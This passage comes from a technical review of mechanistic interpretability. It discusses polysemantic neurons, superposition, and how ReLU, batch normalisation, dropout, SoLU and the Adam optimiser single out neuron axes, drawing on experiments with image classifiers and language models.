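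Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden ReLU in this version of the model does nothing useful for copying a list of numbers, and that a network with an extra constant on each hidden neuron learns to keep all activations positive, so the ReLU has no effect. They therefore trained other networks to compute the absolute value of each feature, which does require ReLU. If features don't share neurons, each feature needs two, one for positive values and one for negative, so the 40 neurons in their network could handle only 20 of its 100 features. Again, neurons responded to a single feature when features were often active and to several when features were rare.

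At intermediate sparsity, many of these neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for a few others. Their strongest activations come almost entirely from the main feature, and the other features show up only at lower activation levels. The dog-face neuron that Yosinski and colleagues described, which also responded to flowers, shows the same pattern.

### How far the small networks resemble image networks

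Some predictions from the small networks fit what researchers have seen in image classifiers. Features in later layers, such as floppy ears, occur less often than edges, so later layers should have more mixed neurons. Elhage and colleagues say this is true of GoogLeNet, though they give no figures. They also found that when features in the small networks had to share dimensions, those that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions. Such features interfere little with each other because at most one is active at a time. This supports the suggestion by Olah and colleagues that a neuron can respond to both cars and dogs because the two rarely appear together.

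Researchers from Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced many of the results, so there is little doubt about how the small networks behave. It is harder to tell whether real images have the kind of features assumed in these experiments. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) notes that if features vary independently in the data, one can be confident that a neuron combining them is polysemantic. But the features in photographs are not independent, and researchers have to guess what they are. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of their work applies to real networks. They showed that ordinary training can produce superposition, but they did not show that superposition explains neuron 55.

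### Explanations without overcrowding

Neurons can also become polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated features, when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Lecomte and colleagues (2023) traced some cases to the random weights at the start of training. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes their work, several features can begin closest to the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that favours sparse activity can then keep them there. They proved this for simplified models and observed it in trained ones. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), they showed that a constant fraction of these collisions can leave neurons polysemantic even when neurons outnumber features.

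Some features are likely to share a neuron by chance, even when there are many more neurons than features. If each of 100 features is assigned at random to one of 100 neurons, about 63 of them will share a neuron with another feature. With 1,000 neurons, about nine still will. Comparing networks trained from different starting weights could help to distinguish this incidental sharing from superposition. If the sharing is incidental, each network should mix a different set of features. In Elhage and colleagues' small networks, which features shared a direction depended strongly on which ones occurred together, so superposition should produce some of the same combinations repeatedly.

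Neurons may also respond to unrelated things because the features are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons, like fur and wheels in the rotated two-neuron layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) gives this as a cause of polysemantic neurons in layers without a privileged basis. A single rotation would then give every feature its own axis, which no rotation could do under superposition. The learned rotations that Doumanoglou and colleagues tested matched labels better than neurons did in several image networks, so misalignment may explain some of the mixing. But this doesn't show that a rotation can separate every feature, since a layer with superposition could also have some axes that match labels better than its neurons do.

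A neuron may also seem to respond to unrelated things only because the labels miss what those things share. The vertical-rail neuron looked polysemantic because the dataset had no word for rails, and the fc6 neuron may respond to something like the outline of goggles. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) raises a similar problem in language models, where a neuron that seems to respond to several concepts may be responding to a single word with several meanings. A missing label is a less convincing explanation for neuron 55, since its optimised images show distinct parts of cats and cars, but these could still share a property that nobody has noticed.

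All these causes could operate in the same layer, and a list of what activates each neuron is compatible with any of them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* argues that evidence for superposition requires recovering more features from a layer than it has neurons. Fitting a classifier to each labelled concept is not enough to show this. Fong and Vedaldi did so for far more concepts than the layer had neurons, but many of those concepts overlap. A classifier could recognise a bedroom from the bed and the lamp, for example, even if the layer had no separate bedroom feature. Sparse autoencoders are one attempt to find the features themselves, by learning a large set of directions from a layer's activations without using labels.

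## Why element-wise activations, batch normalisation and dropout single out the neuron axes

Randomly rotating the axes of AlexNet's conv5 removed 80% of its unique detectors, so the neuron axes of that layer differ from typical directions. A purely linear network has no preferred axes, so the difference must come from something that acts on each neuron separately. Candidates include activation functions, batch normalisation, dropout and optimisers such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight.

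The same test works for every kind of layer. Let h be a list of activations, R a rotation and f the operation that the layer performs. If rotating before the operation, f(Rh), gives the same result as rotating after it, Rf(h), for every h and R, then the operation works the same way in all directions and can't single out any axes. For example, doubling every activation passes this test because 2(Rh) = R(2h).

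### ReLU

Take h = (1, −1) and a rotation by 45 degrees, which turns (a, b) into ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2).

- Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged.
- Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), and rotating this gives (0.71, 0.71).

The results differ, and later layers can't always correct for the difference. For the opposite input, (−1, 1), rotating first gives (−1.41, 0), which ReLU turns into (0, 0), the same output as for an input that activates nothing. Without the rotation, ReLU would output (0, 1).

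Some changes of axes are still harmless. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* looks for every matrix A that has a partner B satisfying

σ(Ah) = Bσ(h) for every h

where σ is the activation function. A network could apply such an A before the activation function and cancel B in the next layer's weights. For ReLU, A can only reorder the neurons and multiply each one by a positive number. Doubling a neuron's input doubles its output, for instance, and halving its outgoing weights cancels this. The sigmoid function, which squeezes every value into the range from 0 to 1, allows only reordering. *Relative Representations* (2024) notes that GELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU, also allows nothing beyond reordering and rescaling.

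Reordering only gives a channel a new number, and rescaling multiplies its whole activation map by one factor, so neither changes the image regions where its top 0.5% of activations fall. In this sense, ReLU leaves only one set of axes. The 2022 paper also proves the converse, that if these permitted changes map a finite set of directions onto itself, every direction in the set must lie along a neuron axis.

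The researchers tested the theory on a five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They transformed the inputs to a ReLU layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers for 50 passes through the data. The network lost significantly less accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation.

This shows that ReLU singles out the neuron axes, but not that features line up with them. To test whether they do, the researchers compared two versions of a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. Each block in a ResNet adds its result to its own input, and only the standard version applies ReLU to this sum. They rotated the outputs by increasing amounts and counted detectors with Network Dissection. The number of detectors fell as the rotation increased in the standard version, as it had in AlexNet, but stayed about the same in the modified version.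 It rose in ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function at this point.

This is the best evidence that ReLU causes the alignment in image classifiers, because the two ResNets differ in only one respect. One weakness is that both networks without the final ReLU had far fewer detectors to begin with, so the number had less room to fall, but that can't explain why it rose in ConvNeXt. The modified ResNet also kept its batch normalisation, which acts on each channel separately, but this wasn't enough to make the neurons in this layer match labels better than random directions did.

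### Batch normalisation

A network trains on batches of images, and batch normalisation uses the statistics of each batch to keep activations in a convenient range. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Decorrelated Batch Normalization*, give the standard formula for one neuron:

x̂ = γ(x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are the neuron's mean and variance over the batch, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In a convolutional layer, the mean and variance are taken over all positions in a channel and all images in the batch. Training adjusts γ and β, which give each channel its own scale and offset.

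Batch normalisation singles out the neuron axes because rotating the channels before normalising gives a different result from rotating them afterwards. Suppose two independent channels have a mean of 0 and variances of 4 and 1, ignoring γ, β and ε. If we normalise first, both variances become 1, and the channels stay uncorrelated when we rotate them by 45 degrees. If we rotate first, each new channel has a variance of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 and their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so their correlation is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. Normalising then divides both channels by the same number, which leaves the correlation at 0.6.

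Batch normalisation singles out the neuron axes in a weaker sense than ReLU. On any batch, it only shifts and rescales each channel, which the next layer's weights could undo. It therefore affects the axes through training, not by limiting what the network can compute. After training, the network uses fixed values for μ and σ², so batch normalisation becomes an ordinary linear step.

In experiments, batch normalisation has made neurons less interpretable. Bau and colleagues added it to every convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on 205 kinds of scene. Accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of detectors in conv5 dropped sharply. Three more copies of the standard network, trained from different starting weights, had similar numbers of detectors, so the drop is probably not due to chance, although only one network had batch normalisation.

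Ablation results are similar. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation to an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, accuracy hardly changed, but removing a single neuron from any convolutional layer did less damage to the worst-hit class. Morcos and colleagues trained four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with batch normalisation and four without it, then removed channels in random order. The networks with batch normalisation consistently kept more of their accuracy.

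Morcos and colleagues also found that batch normalisation substantially lowered the class selectivity of channels but raised their mutual information with the class. Mutual information measures how much a channel's activation reduces uncertainty about the class, across all classes. The channels thus carried more information overall but concentrated it less on single classes. As the earlier lamp example showed, a neuron can have low class selectivity without being mixed, so the drop in detectors is more direct evidence of mixing.

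Batch normalisation doesn't prevent detectors from forming. The 152-layer ResNet that ranked first in Bau and colleagues' comparison of architectures uses it throughout. But that ResNet also has 2,048 channels in its last convolutional layer, compared with 256 in AlexNet, and differs in many other ways, so comparing AlexNet with and without batch normalisation is a better way to judge the effect.

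### The whitening explanation

Bau and colleagues suggested that batch normalisation "whitens" the activations, which would make it easy for the axes to rotate during training. Its effect on detectors might then resemble that of a random rotation. Whitening removes all correlations between channels and gives each channel a variance of 1. Whitened activations stay whitened after any rotation, so a layer that ensured only whitening would have no preferred axes.

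However, as Huang and colleagues explain, standard batch normalisation centres and scales the activations without decorrelating them, so it doesn't whiten them. Two channels with a correlation of 0.6 still have that correlation afterwards. If we then rotate them by 45 degrees, their variances become 0.4 and 1.6. Normalising again would stretch the first and shrink the second, so the result still depends on the choice of axes.

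Huang and colleagues built layers that do whiten, using two methods. Both find the directions in which a batch is uncorrelated and rescale each to a variance of 1. PCA whitening uses these directions as the new axes, sorted by their original variance. ZCA whitening adds a rotation back to the old axes. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, ZCA whitening multiplies the centred activations by Σ^(−1/2). Rotating the activations changes their covariance to RΣRᵀ, so for centred activations h,

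(RΣRᵀ)^(−1/2)Rh = RΣ^(−1/2)RᵀRh = RΣ^(−1/2)h

ZCA whitening therefore passes the rotation test. It has the property that Bau and colleagues attributed to batch normalisation.

With PCA whitening, two directions with similar variances can change order from one batch to the next, which swaps the inputs to the next layer. A four-layer network trained on MNIST with PCA whitening did about as well as random guessing, while ZCA whitening made training faster than no whitening. Training seems to require each axis to keep roughly the same content from batch to batch, whichever axes are used.

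A weaker version of the whitening explanation might still be right. If a layer's channels are almost uncorrelated, batch normalisation leaves them nearly white, and further rotation makes little difference to the normalisation. But AlexNet also applies ReLU, which does depend on the axes. And if the explanation is right, some rotation of the batch-normalised layer should recover the lost detectors, which Bau and colleagues didn't test.

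Alternatively, the centring may matter more than the scaling. Networks typically apply batch normalisation just before the activation function. A channel centred on zero is positive at roughly half of all positions unless the learned offset β shifts it. A clean detector for an uncommon object should be positive at far fewer positions, so batch normalisation might make such detectors harder to learn. None of these experiments tested this either.

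### Dropout

During training, dropout sets each neuron to zero with probability p and divides the remaining activations by 1 − p, which keeps each neuron's average activation the same. After training, the network uses all its neurons.

We can apply the rotation test to dropout with h = (1, 0) and p = 0.5. Dropout turns h into (0, 0) or (2, 0), each half of the time, and rotating these by 45 degrees gives (0, 0) or (1.41, 1.41). If we rotate first, h becomes (0.71, 0.71), and dropout then gives (0, 0), (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41) or (1.41, 1.41), each a quarter of the time. The two sets of outcomes differ, so dropout singles out the neuron axes. Random noise with the same variance in every direction would pass the test.

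The noise that dropout adds depends on how a feature lies relative to the axes. Suppose a neuron in the next layer reads out the sum y = Σ wⱼhⱼ. With dropout, it receives

ỹ = Σ wⱼhⱼmⱼ / (1 − p)

where each mⱼ is 1 with probability 1 − p and 0 otherwise. The average of ỹ is still y. Each mⱼ has variance p(1 − p), and the neurons drop out independently, so the variances add up:

Var(ỹ) = Σ wⱼ²hⱼ² × p(1 − p) / (1 − p)² = p/(1 − p) × Σ wⱼ²hⱼ²

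At p = 0.5, the factor in front of the sum is 1. The table compares a feature that lies on one neuron with a feature of the same strength spread evenly over four.

| | One neuron | Four neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Weights | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Output without dropout | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of the output with dropout | 1 | 4 × 0.5² × 0.5² = 0.25 |
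| Chance that the output is 0 | 1/2 | 1/16 |

Spreading the feature across several neurons cuts the variance to a quarter. The effect of dropout therefore depends on the neuron axes, but a feature that lies along one of them is the hardest to read out reliably.

When a feature is spread over four neurons, each neuron is polysemantic only if it also responds to other features. If none of them do, all four activation maps highlight the same regions.

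Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, extended this kind of calculation to a whole network with one hidden layer and no activation function. They assumed uncorrelated inputs with a variance of 1 and measured errors by their squares. Training with dropout then minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty:

p/(1 − p) × Σ ‖uᵢ‖²‖vᵢ‖²

Here vᵢ lists the weights into hidden neuron i, and uᵢ lists the weights out of it. Rotating the hidden layer leaves the ordinary loss unchanged but can change the penalty. They proved that in the best solutions, ‖uᵢ‖‖vᵢ‖ is the same for every neuron, so no neuron has more influence than another. Their smallest example is a network with one input, one output and two hidden neurons, where each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are equal. The best weights lie along directions such as (1, 1), halfway between the axes.

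Equal influence doesn't always require spreading features across neurons. When the incoming and outgoing weights are the same, the penalty is proportional to Σ ‖uᵢ‖⁴. If two features at right angles have squared lengths of 3 and 1, this sum is 3² + 1² = 10 when each has its own neuron and 2² + 2² = 8 when both are spread evenly over the two neurons. If both squared lengths are 2, the sum is 8 either way. Spreading a feature makes its own readout less noisy but adds noise to the readouts of other features that share its neurons. For equally strong features, these effects cancel in the total.

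### Which layer the dropout acts on

When Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet without dropout, conv5 had more texture detectors but fewer object detectors, and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 49.2%. Dropout thus seemed to help object detectors form, which appears to contradict this analysis. But the experiment didn't test the effect of dropping the scored neurons themselves, because AlexNet normally applies dropout only in its fully connected layers, which come after conv5.

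Zhou and colleagues tested that by training an AlexNet that also dropped half of the conv5 channels at random in each training batch. Conv5 had far fewer detectors as a result, and removing any one channel after training did much less damage to the worst-hit class. This is what the noise calculation predicts. Accuracy was 2% lower than in the standard network.

In conv4, the layer before, removing single channels did more damage than usual to the most affected class. Zhou and colleagues describe this as compensation. Dropout may therefore spread information in the layer where it acts and concentrate it in the layer before. That would also explain the result from Bau and colleagues, since conv5 comes just before the fully connected layers with dropout. But only two comparisons support this pattern, and they used different measures.

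Morcos and colleagues expected a network that memorises its training images to respond to dropout by copying information to several neurons, but only as many as dropout requires. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST with dropout probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The networks lost little training accuracy until the fraction of removed neurons exceeded the dropout probability. Beyond that point, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on the correct ones. Withstanding ablation is therefore weak evidence about whether neurons mix features, because a network could also withstand it by keeping several unmixed copies of each detector.

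### A privileged basis without aligned features

ReLU, batch normalisation and dropout all give a layer a privileged basis. In the experiments on image classifiers, however, features matched neurons better in layers with ReLU and worse in layers with batch normalisation or dropout.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues call a layer basis-aligned if each feature's direction has only one nonzero weight, and partially basis-aligned if each direction has only a few. They treat a privileged basis as a precondition for asking whether neurons are interpretable, not as evidence that they are. AlexNet seems to be partially aligned, since Fong and Vedaldi found that small groups of conv5 neurons worked best for highlighting objects and parts.

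Other common operations also differ in how they treat the axes. Layer normalisation works on one input at a time, subtracting the mean over all neurons and dividing by their standard deviation. To keep activations or weights small, an L1 penalty adds the sum of their absolute values to the loss, and an L2 penalty adds the sum of their squares.

| Operation | Effect of a 45-degree rotation | What it singles out |
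|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Changes the result, because it moves the direction (1, 1) | The direction in which all neurons are equal; a learned scale for each neuron also singles out the axes |
| Max pooling over two positions, (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Pooling first gives (0, 1.41), rotating first gives (0.71, 0.71) | The neuron axes |
| L1 penalty on (1, 0) | Rises from 1 to 1.41 | The neuron axes, with the lowest penalty along them |
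| L2 penalty on (1, 0) | Stays at 1 | No direction |

L1 penalties and dropout both depend on the neuron axes, but they have nearly opposite effects on a single feature. An L1 penalty is lowest when the feature uses one neuron, while dropout noise is lowest when it uses many. Rotations don't change an L2 penalty, but the penalty restricts rescaling, which ReLU alone would permit.

### An activation function designed to align features

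If the activation function influences whether features line up with neurons, a different function might improve the alignment. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tested this in language models. These have no image regions, but their neurons raise the same question about mixed features. The new function, SoLU, is

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax raises e to the power of each neuron's value and divides the result by the sum of these powers over all neurons, which gives shares that add up to 1. SoLU multiplies each neuron's value by its share. Unlike ReLU, SoLU makes large values suppress smaller ones in other neurons. For example, it turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into about (2, 0, 2, 0).

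SoLU also shrinks features that are spread over many neurons. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4. SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), which is almost as long, and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1.

On its own, SoLU made models perform like standard ones 30% to 50% smaller. Adding layer normalisation after SoLU removed this penalty. Elhage and colleagues then compared these models with standard ones at five sizes, from one layer to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. For each of 60 neurons per model, an evaluator spent one or two minutes looking at text excerpts that strongly activated it. A neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The evaluators were on the research team, but they didn't know which kind of model a neuron came from.

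In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% in the standard versions to about 60% in the SoLU versions. In the 64-layer model, it rose only from 33% to 42%. A 16-layer model with the extra layer normalisation but not SoLU scored about halfway between the standard and SoLU versions, so part of the improvement may not come from SoLU.

The layer normalisation also weakens the case that SoLU removes mixing. It divides the activations by their overall spread, which scales suppressed vectors back up. It even cancels the denominator of softmax:

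LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x × eˣ)

Elhage and colleagues suspected that features spread over several neurons could survive as small activations, which layer normalisation then enlarges. One of them sorted about 1,000 examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to these words after layer normalisation than before. The check was informal and unblinded, but its result fits their suspicion. They concluded that SoLU makes some features easier to find while hiding others.

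They later warned that strong activations show only whether a neuron is clean when it is most active. Further experiments made them doubt that this predicts whether it is clean in general, especially when researchers choose a design because it makes the strongest activations look clean. The rise from 35% to 60% is therefore good evidence that an activation function can change what neurons respond to most strongly, but weak evidence that it reduces mixing overall.

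### Rotating the activation function

In ordinary networks, the neuron axes are also the axes of the activation function, so one can't tell which of the two attracts the activations. George Bird separated them in *The Spotlight Resonance Method* by rotating the activation function. The usual tanh function squeezes each neuron's value into the range from −1 to 1. Bird's version does the same along a different set of perpendicular directions, b₁ to bₙ:

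σ(x) = Σ tanh(x · bᵢ)bᵢ

If the activation function makes activations gather around the neurons, then in such a network they should gather around the directions bᵢ instead, but if the cause is something else, they should still gather around the neurons.

To measure this, Bird takes two of the axes and rotates a pointer through a full circle in their plane. At each angle, the method calculates the share of inputs whose activation vectors lie within a fixed angle of the pointer, about 26 degrees in the main experiment. It then repeats this for other pairs of axes. If the activations gather around the axes, the share peaks whenever the pointer lines up with an axis.

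The networks were small autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. Bird trained them on MNIST and CIFAR images and measured the compressed layer. To avoid other sources of a privileged basis, Bird left out normalisation and regularisation, and used ordinary gradient descent with momentum and starting weights that favoured no direction. In the main experiment, no activation function came before the measured layer, so the limited range of tanh couldn't have shaped the activations directly.

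The shares were very low before training, but after training they peaked at the axes of the activation function. In some planes, the peaks contained about 90% of the inputs, while in many others the share stayed close to zero. When Bird repeated the measurement in a ten-neuron network with the neuron axes and with random axes, neither showed comparable peaks. The activations aligned with the activation function's axes rather than the neuron axes, even though the change left the neurons in place, which supports the explanation suggested by the ResNet experiment.

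The method measures only where activations gather, so to look at meaning, Bird compared image classes along a few hand-picked axes of the activation function. In one CIFAR network, activations along one axis were strongly negative for ships and aeroplanes and positive for frogs, horses and deer. Bird interpreted this as a contrast between woodland and sky or water. Another axis seemed to separate vehicles from pets. These readings are subjective, and some axes showed no such differences between classes. The networks were fully connected, so none of their neurons had an activation map.

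In some small networks, the activations gathered as far from the axes as possible. The activation function in these networks had evenly spaced axes, one more than the layer had neurons. In larger networks with the same kind of function, the activations gathered around the axes instead. Bird suggests that avoiding the axes could increase capacity. For an ordinary element-wise function, a 24-neuron layer has 48 directions along its axes, counting positive and negative separately, but about 16.8 million diagonal directions that use all the neurons equally. But the diagonal directions are much closer together, so features that use them would interfere more.

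## 2023 to 2026: optimisers, hard tasks and axes shared between networks

In the ResNet comparison and in Bird's autoencoders, the activation function seemed to determine which axes were special. It can't be the whole explanation, because a few axes also stand out in the residual stream of transformers, the architecture behind language models and many recent image models. The residual stream is the running sum that a transformer's layers read from and add to. No element-wise activation function acts on it, so one would expect its axes to be more or less arbitrary.

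### A few very large coordinates

Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates of the residual stream in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. In 2023, Elhage and colleagues asked why such large values would fall on single coordinates. If features lay along random directions, each feature would contribute only about 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates, or about 1/36 in their language model, which had 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. But a typical layer of that model had 20 to 60 coordinates with values far outside the usual range.

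To avoid relying on a cut-off for "large", they used kurtosis, which measures how much a set of numbers is dominated by extreme values. For one token (a word or piece of a word) with activations h₁ to h_d and mean μ, it is

kurtosis = average of (hᵢ − μ)⁴ / (average of (hᵢ − μ)²)²

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space are close to normally distributed, and so are those of a sum of features that lie along random directions. A stream with no preferred axes should therefore have a kurtosis of about 3. If one of 1,280 coordinates is far larger than all the others, the kurtosis is close to 1,280. Elhage and colleagues found values far above 3 in the model's own axes and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. A high kurtosis shows that some axes are special, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule them out.

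They then tested possible causes, including layer normalisation, which depends slightly on the axes. They replaced it with an axis-independent version that divides by the root mean square and multiplies by a single learned number. The new model performed just as well, and its extreme values were, if anything, more extreme.

Rounding was another possible explanation. Computers store each activation with a limited number of digits, and adding numbers of very different sizes loses precision, so a model might benefit from keeping large features in their own coordinates. Elhage and colleagues trained two models with fixed random rotations in every connection to the stream. In the first, all layers shared one rotation, so they computed in one set of axes while the stream carried information in another. In the second, every connection had its own rotation, so no two layers worked in the same axes.

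Both models reached about the same loss as the original, which would be surprising if the model needed special axes to limit rounding errors. The kurtosis in the stream itself was almost exactly 3 in both. In the model with a shared rotation, the extreme values reappeared in the axes in which the layers computed, but with separate rotations they nearly vanished there too. So the outliers seem to build up when many layers work in the same axes, and the model doesn't need them. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the cause was Adam, the strongest remaining influence that treated the axes differently from other directions, but said they hadn't proved it.

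### Why Adam depends on the axes

An optimiser changes a network's weights using the gradient, a list of how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient g, multiplied by a step size η. Suppose we rotate the weights w to Rw and compensate elsewhere so that the network computes the same function. The gradient then becomes Rg, and one step gives

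Rw − ηRg = R(w − ηg)

We would get the same result by taking the step first and rotating afterwards. The rotated network stays a rotated copy of the original throughout training, so gradient descent can't favour any axes. The same holds for momentum, which replaces the current gradient with a weighted sum of past ones.

Adam gives each weight its own step size. It keeps a running average mᵢ of each weight's gradient and another, vᵢ, of the squared gradient, and changes the weight by

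−η × mᵢ / (√vᵢ + ε)

where ε is a small constant. On the first step, after a standard correction, mᵢ is the gradient gᵢ and vᵢ is gᵢ². Ignoring ε, every weight with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by η, however large or small its gradient is. Take a gradient of (3, 1), set η to 1, and leave out the minus sign:

- Applying Adam first gives (1, 1), and rotating this by 45 degrees gives (0, 1.41).
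- Rotating the gradient first gives (1.41, 2.83), which Adam turns into (1, 1).

The two steps point in different directions. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, attributes the difference to Adam's squaring of each gradient entry, because squaring and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then squaring. Adam's behaviour stays the same only when the coordinates are reordered or their signs are flipped. If Adam used one average squared gradient for all the weights, it would commute with rotation, as gradient descent does. Muon and Shampoo, which rescale a whole matrix of gradients at once, also commute with rotation.

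Singh also proved a general rule for optimisers that use only the current gradient. If G is the matrix of gradients and Q a rotation applied from the right, the update commutes with every such rotation exactly when it has the form

update = H(GGᵀ)G

where H can be any matrix computed from GGᵀ. This works because GGᵀ stays the same when GQ replaces G: (GQ)(GQ)ᵀ = GQQᵀGᵀ = GGᵀ. Rules that apply a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of G separately, such as taking its sign, never have this form.

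To see the effect in a transformer, Singh used a symmetry in attention, the part of the network that moves information between positions. An attention head scores pairs of positions with two weight matrices, but the scores depend only on a product of the two, so rotating both together leaves the head's function unchanged. Singh trained copies of a model that started with the same function but differently rotated weights. The copies remained indistinguishable under gradient descent, but they separated at the first step under Adam, and the products of their matrices differed by 56% by the end of training.

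The axes of the input can also matter. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, studied two-class problems, where Adam can have an advantage over gradient descent because it tends to learn curved boundaries. Even a small rotation of the data could remove this advantage. Adam then learned a straight boundary that was further from the ideal one than gradient descent's boundary.

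None of this explains why Adam would produce a few very large coordinates. Its first step even suggests the opposite. With a learning rate of 1, if a gradient of length 1 falls on one of four weights, Adam's step also has length 1. If the same gradient is spread evenly over the four, each weight moves by 1 and the step has length 2. So an optimiser can depend on the axes without obviously pulling features towards them the way dropout does. Later steps depend on the history of the gradients, so this calculation doesn't predict where training will end up, and experiments are needed to tell whether Adam causes the outliers.

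### Removing the outliers

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained versions of the language model GPT-2 with different optimisers. The kurtosis of the residual stream was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp and about 3 with gradient descent. Adam and RMSProp both scale each weight's step separately. But the model trained with gradient descent learned most slowly and predicted text worst, so it might have developed outliers later if it had caught up.

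Kaul and colleagues addressed this with a modified optimiser, OrthoAdam. It rotates the gradient, computes Adam's averages in the rotated coordinates and converts the result back into changes to the original weights. OrthoAdam still adapts step sizes as Adam does, but along different axes from the network's. They combined it with a change to attention that stopped heads from concentrating on the first token. In their main comparison, the two changes reduced kurtosis from 1657 to 3.1 without making the model worse. The attention change alone didn't remove the outliers, so most of the improvement must come from the optimiser.

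This is strong evidence that Adam's separate scaling of each weight causes most of the outliers in these models. The outliers also made the standard model harder to compress. It became useless when the researchers stored its weights with only four bits each, while their version lost almost no performance.

A large coordinate is not necessarily meaningful, though. Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates were outliers whatever the input text, and suggested that they are by-products of the optimiser with no corresponding feature in the input. In an image network, the equivalent would be a channel with a value near 50 at every position of every picture. It would greatly raise the kurtosis, but its activation map would highlight no particular region. A channel that is usually 0 and rises to 3 on fur would be far more informative, but would barely affect the kurtosis if other channels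 had values of a similar size.

Small changes in an outlier coordinate could still carry information, so its size doesn't show that it is meaningless. Kurtosis doesn't measure what a neuron responds to. Alignment with the axes of an activation function doesn't require Adam, since Bird's autoencoders showed it after training with ordinary gradient descent with momentum.

### Matching neurons between separately trained systems

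A more informative test is whether separately trained networks end up with the same axes. Their neurons start with different random weights, so there is no reason to expect neuron 12 in one network to resemble neuron 12 in another. But if each neuron in one network closely matches some neuron in the other, something about the task or the architecture must favour those response patterns. A coordinate that is always large wouldn't help produce such a match, because the comparison depends on how responses vary between inputs.

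Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, a study that *Nature Human Behaviour* published in full in 2026, applied this idea to image networks, hearing networks and the brain. A later study, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, uses the same matching score and describes it in detail:

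1. Present the same inputs to both systems and record how each unit responds.
2. For each unit in the second system, find the unit in the first whose responses correlate with it most strongly, positively or negatively.
3. Measure the correlations of these pairs on new inputs and average them.
4. Rotate the first system's axes and repeat the matching.

Several units may have the same best match, which allows comparisons between layers of different widths. The rotation preserves all distances between inputs, so if the score falls, the original axes must have contained something that these distances don't capture.

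Suppose two networks each have one neuron for fur and one for wheels, and that fur and wheels vary independently and by the same amount. Each neuron has a perfect counterpart in the other network, so the score is 1. If the first network is rotated by 45 degrees, each of its new axes is an equal mixture of fur and wheels, and its correlation with either feature is only 0.71. If each network had arranged the two features along its own random directions, a further rotation would not change the score on average.

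Khosla and colleagues found that axes were consistent between individual brains, between networks with different architectures and training goals, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. De Varda and colleagues report that the original axes of convolutional networks and of the brain's perceptual areas come much closer to the best possible rotation than those of language models. This adds important evidence to the rotation test in Network Dissection, which showed only that neurons did better than typical directions. Comparing axes between networks also avoids the problem of missing labels, because the second network takes the place of the list of concepts.

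The match doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning. Under superposition, two networks could easily each have a neuron that responds to both poodles and cars, and these neurons would match perfectly. De Varda and colleagues similarly distinguish axes that recur across systems from axes that align with an interpretable feature. When the brain data come from functional MRI, each measured unit is a voxel, a small block of tissue containing many neurons, so a match with a voxel isn't a match with a single biological neuron.

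Khosla and colleagues also argue that the shared axes are useful, reporting that they require fewer active neurons, need less wiring to later stages and improve generalisation under biologically realistic constraints. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested the effect on performance by training 180 networks on CIFAR-10. Each network was trained to classify images and, in a given layer, either to match a reference network's axes or to avoid them. Matching gave higher accuracy than avoiding in every layer, and the gap was wider in deeper layers.

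This result does not isolate the effect of the axes, because the measure of alignment also took into account the layer's representation as a whole. Networks trained to avoid the reference may have had to give up useful information as well as particular axes. Imitating a network that has already learned the task could also help by itself. A better comparison would train one group to match the reference and another to match a rotated copy of it, so that both learned the same information and geometry but on different axes.

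### How a hard task could force axes to match

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) offer a mathematical explanation for shared axes. They start from the premise that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve a hard task should resemble each other. They prove that under certain conditions this resemblance must extend to individual neurons.

Let z_A and z_B be the values in one layer of networks A and B just before ReLU. The layers are weakly aligned if some fixed matrix T and list of constants a give

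z_B = Tz_A + a for every input

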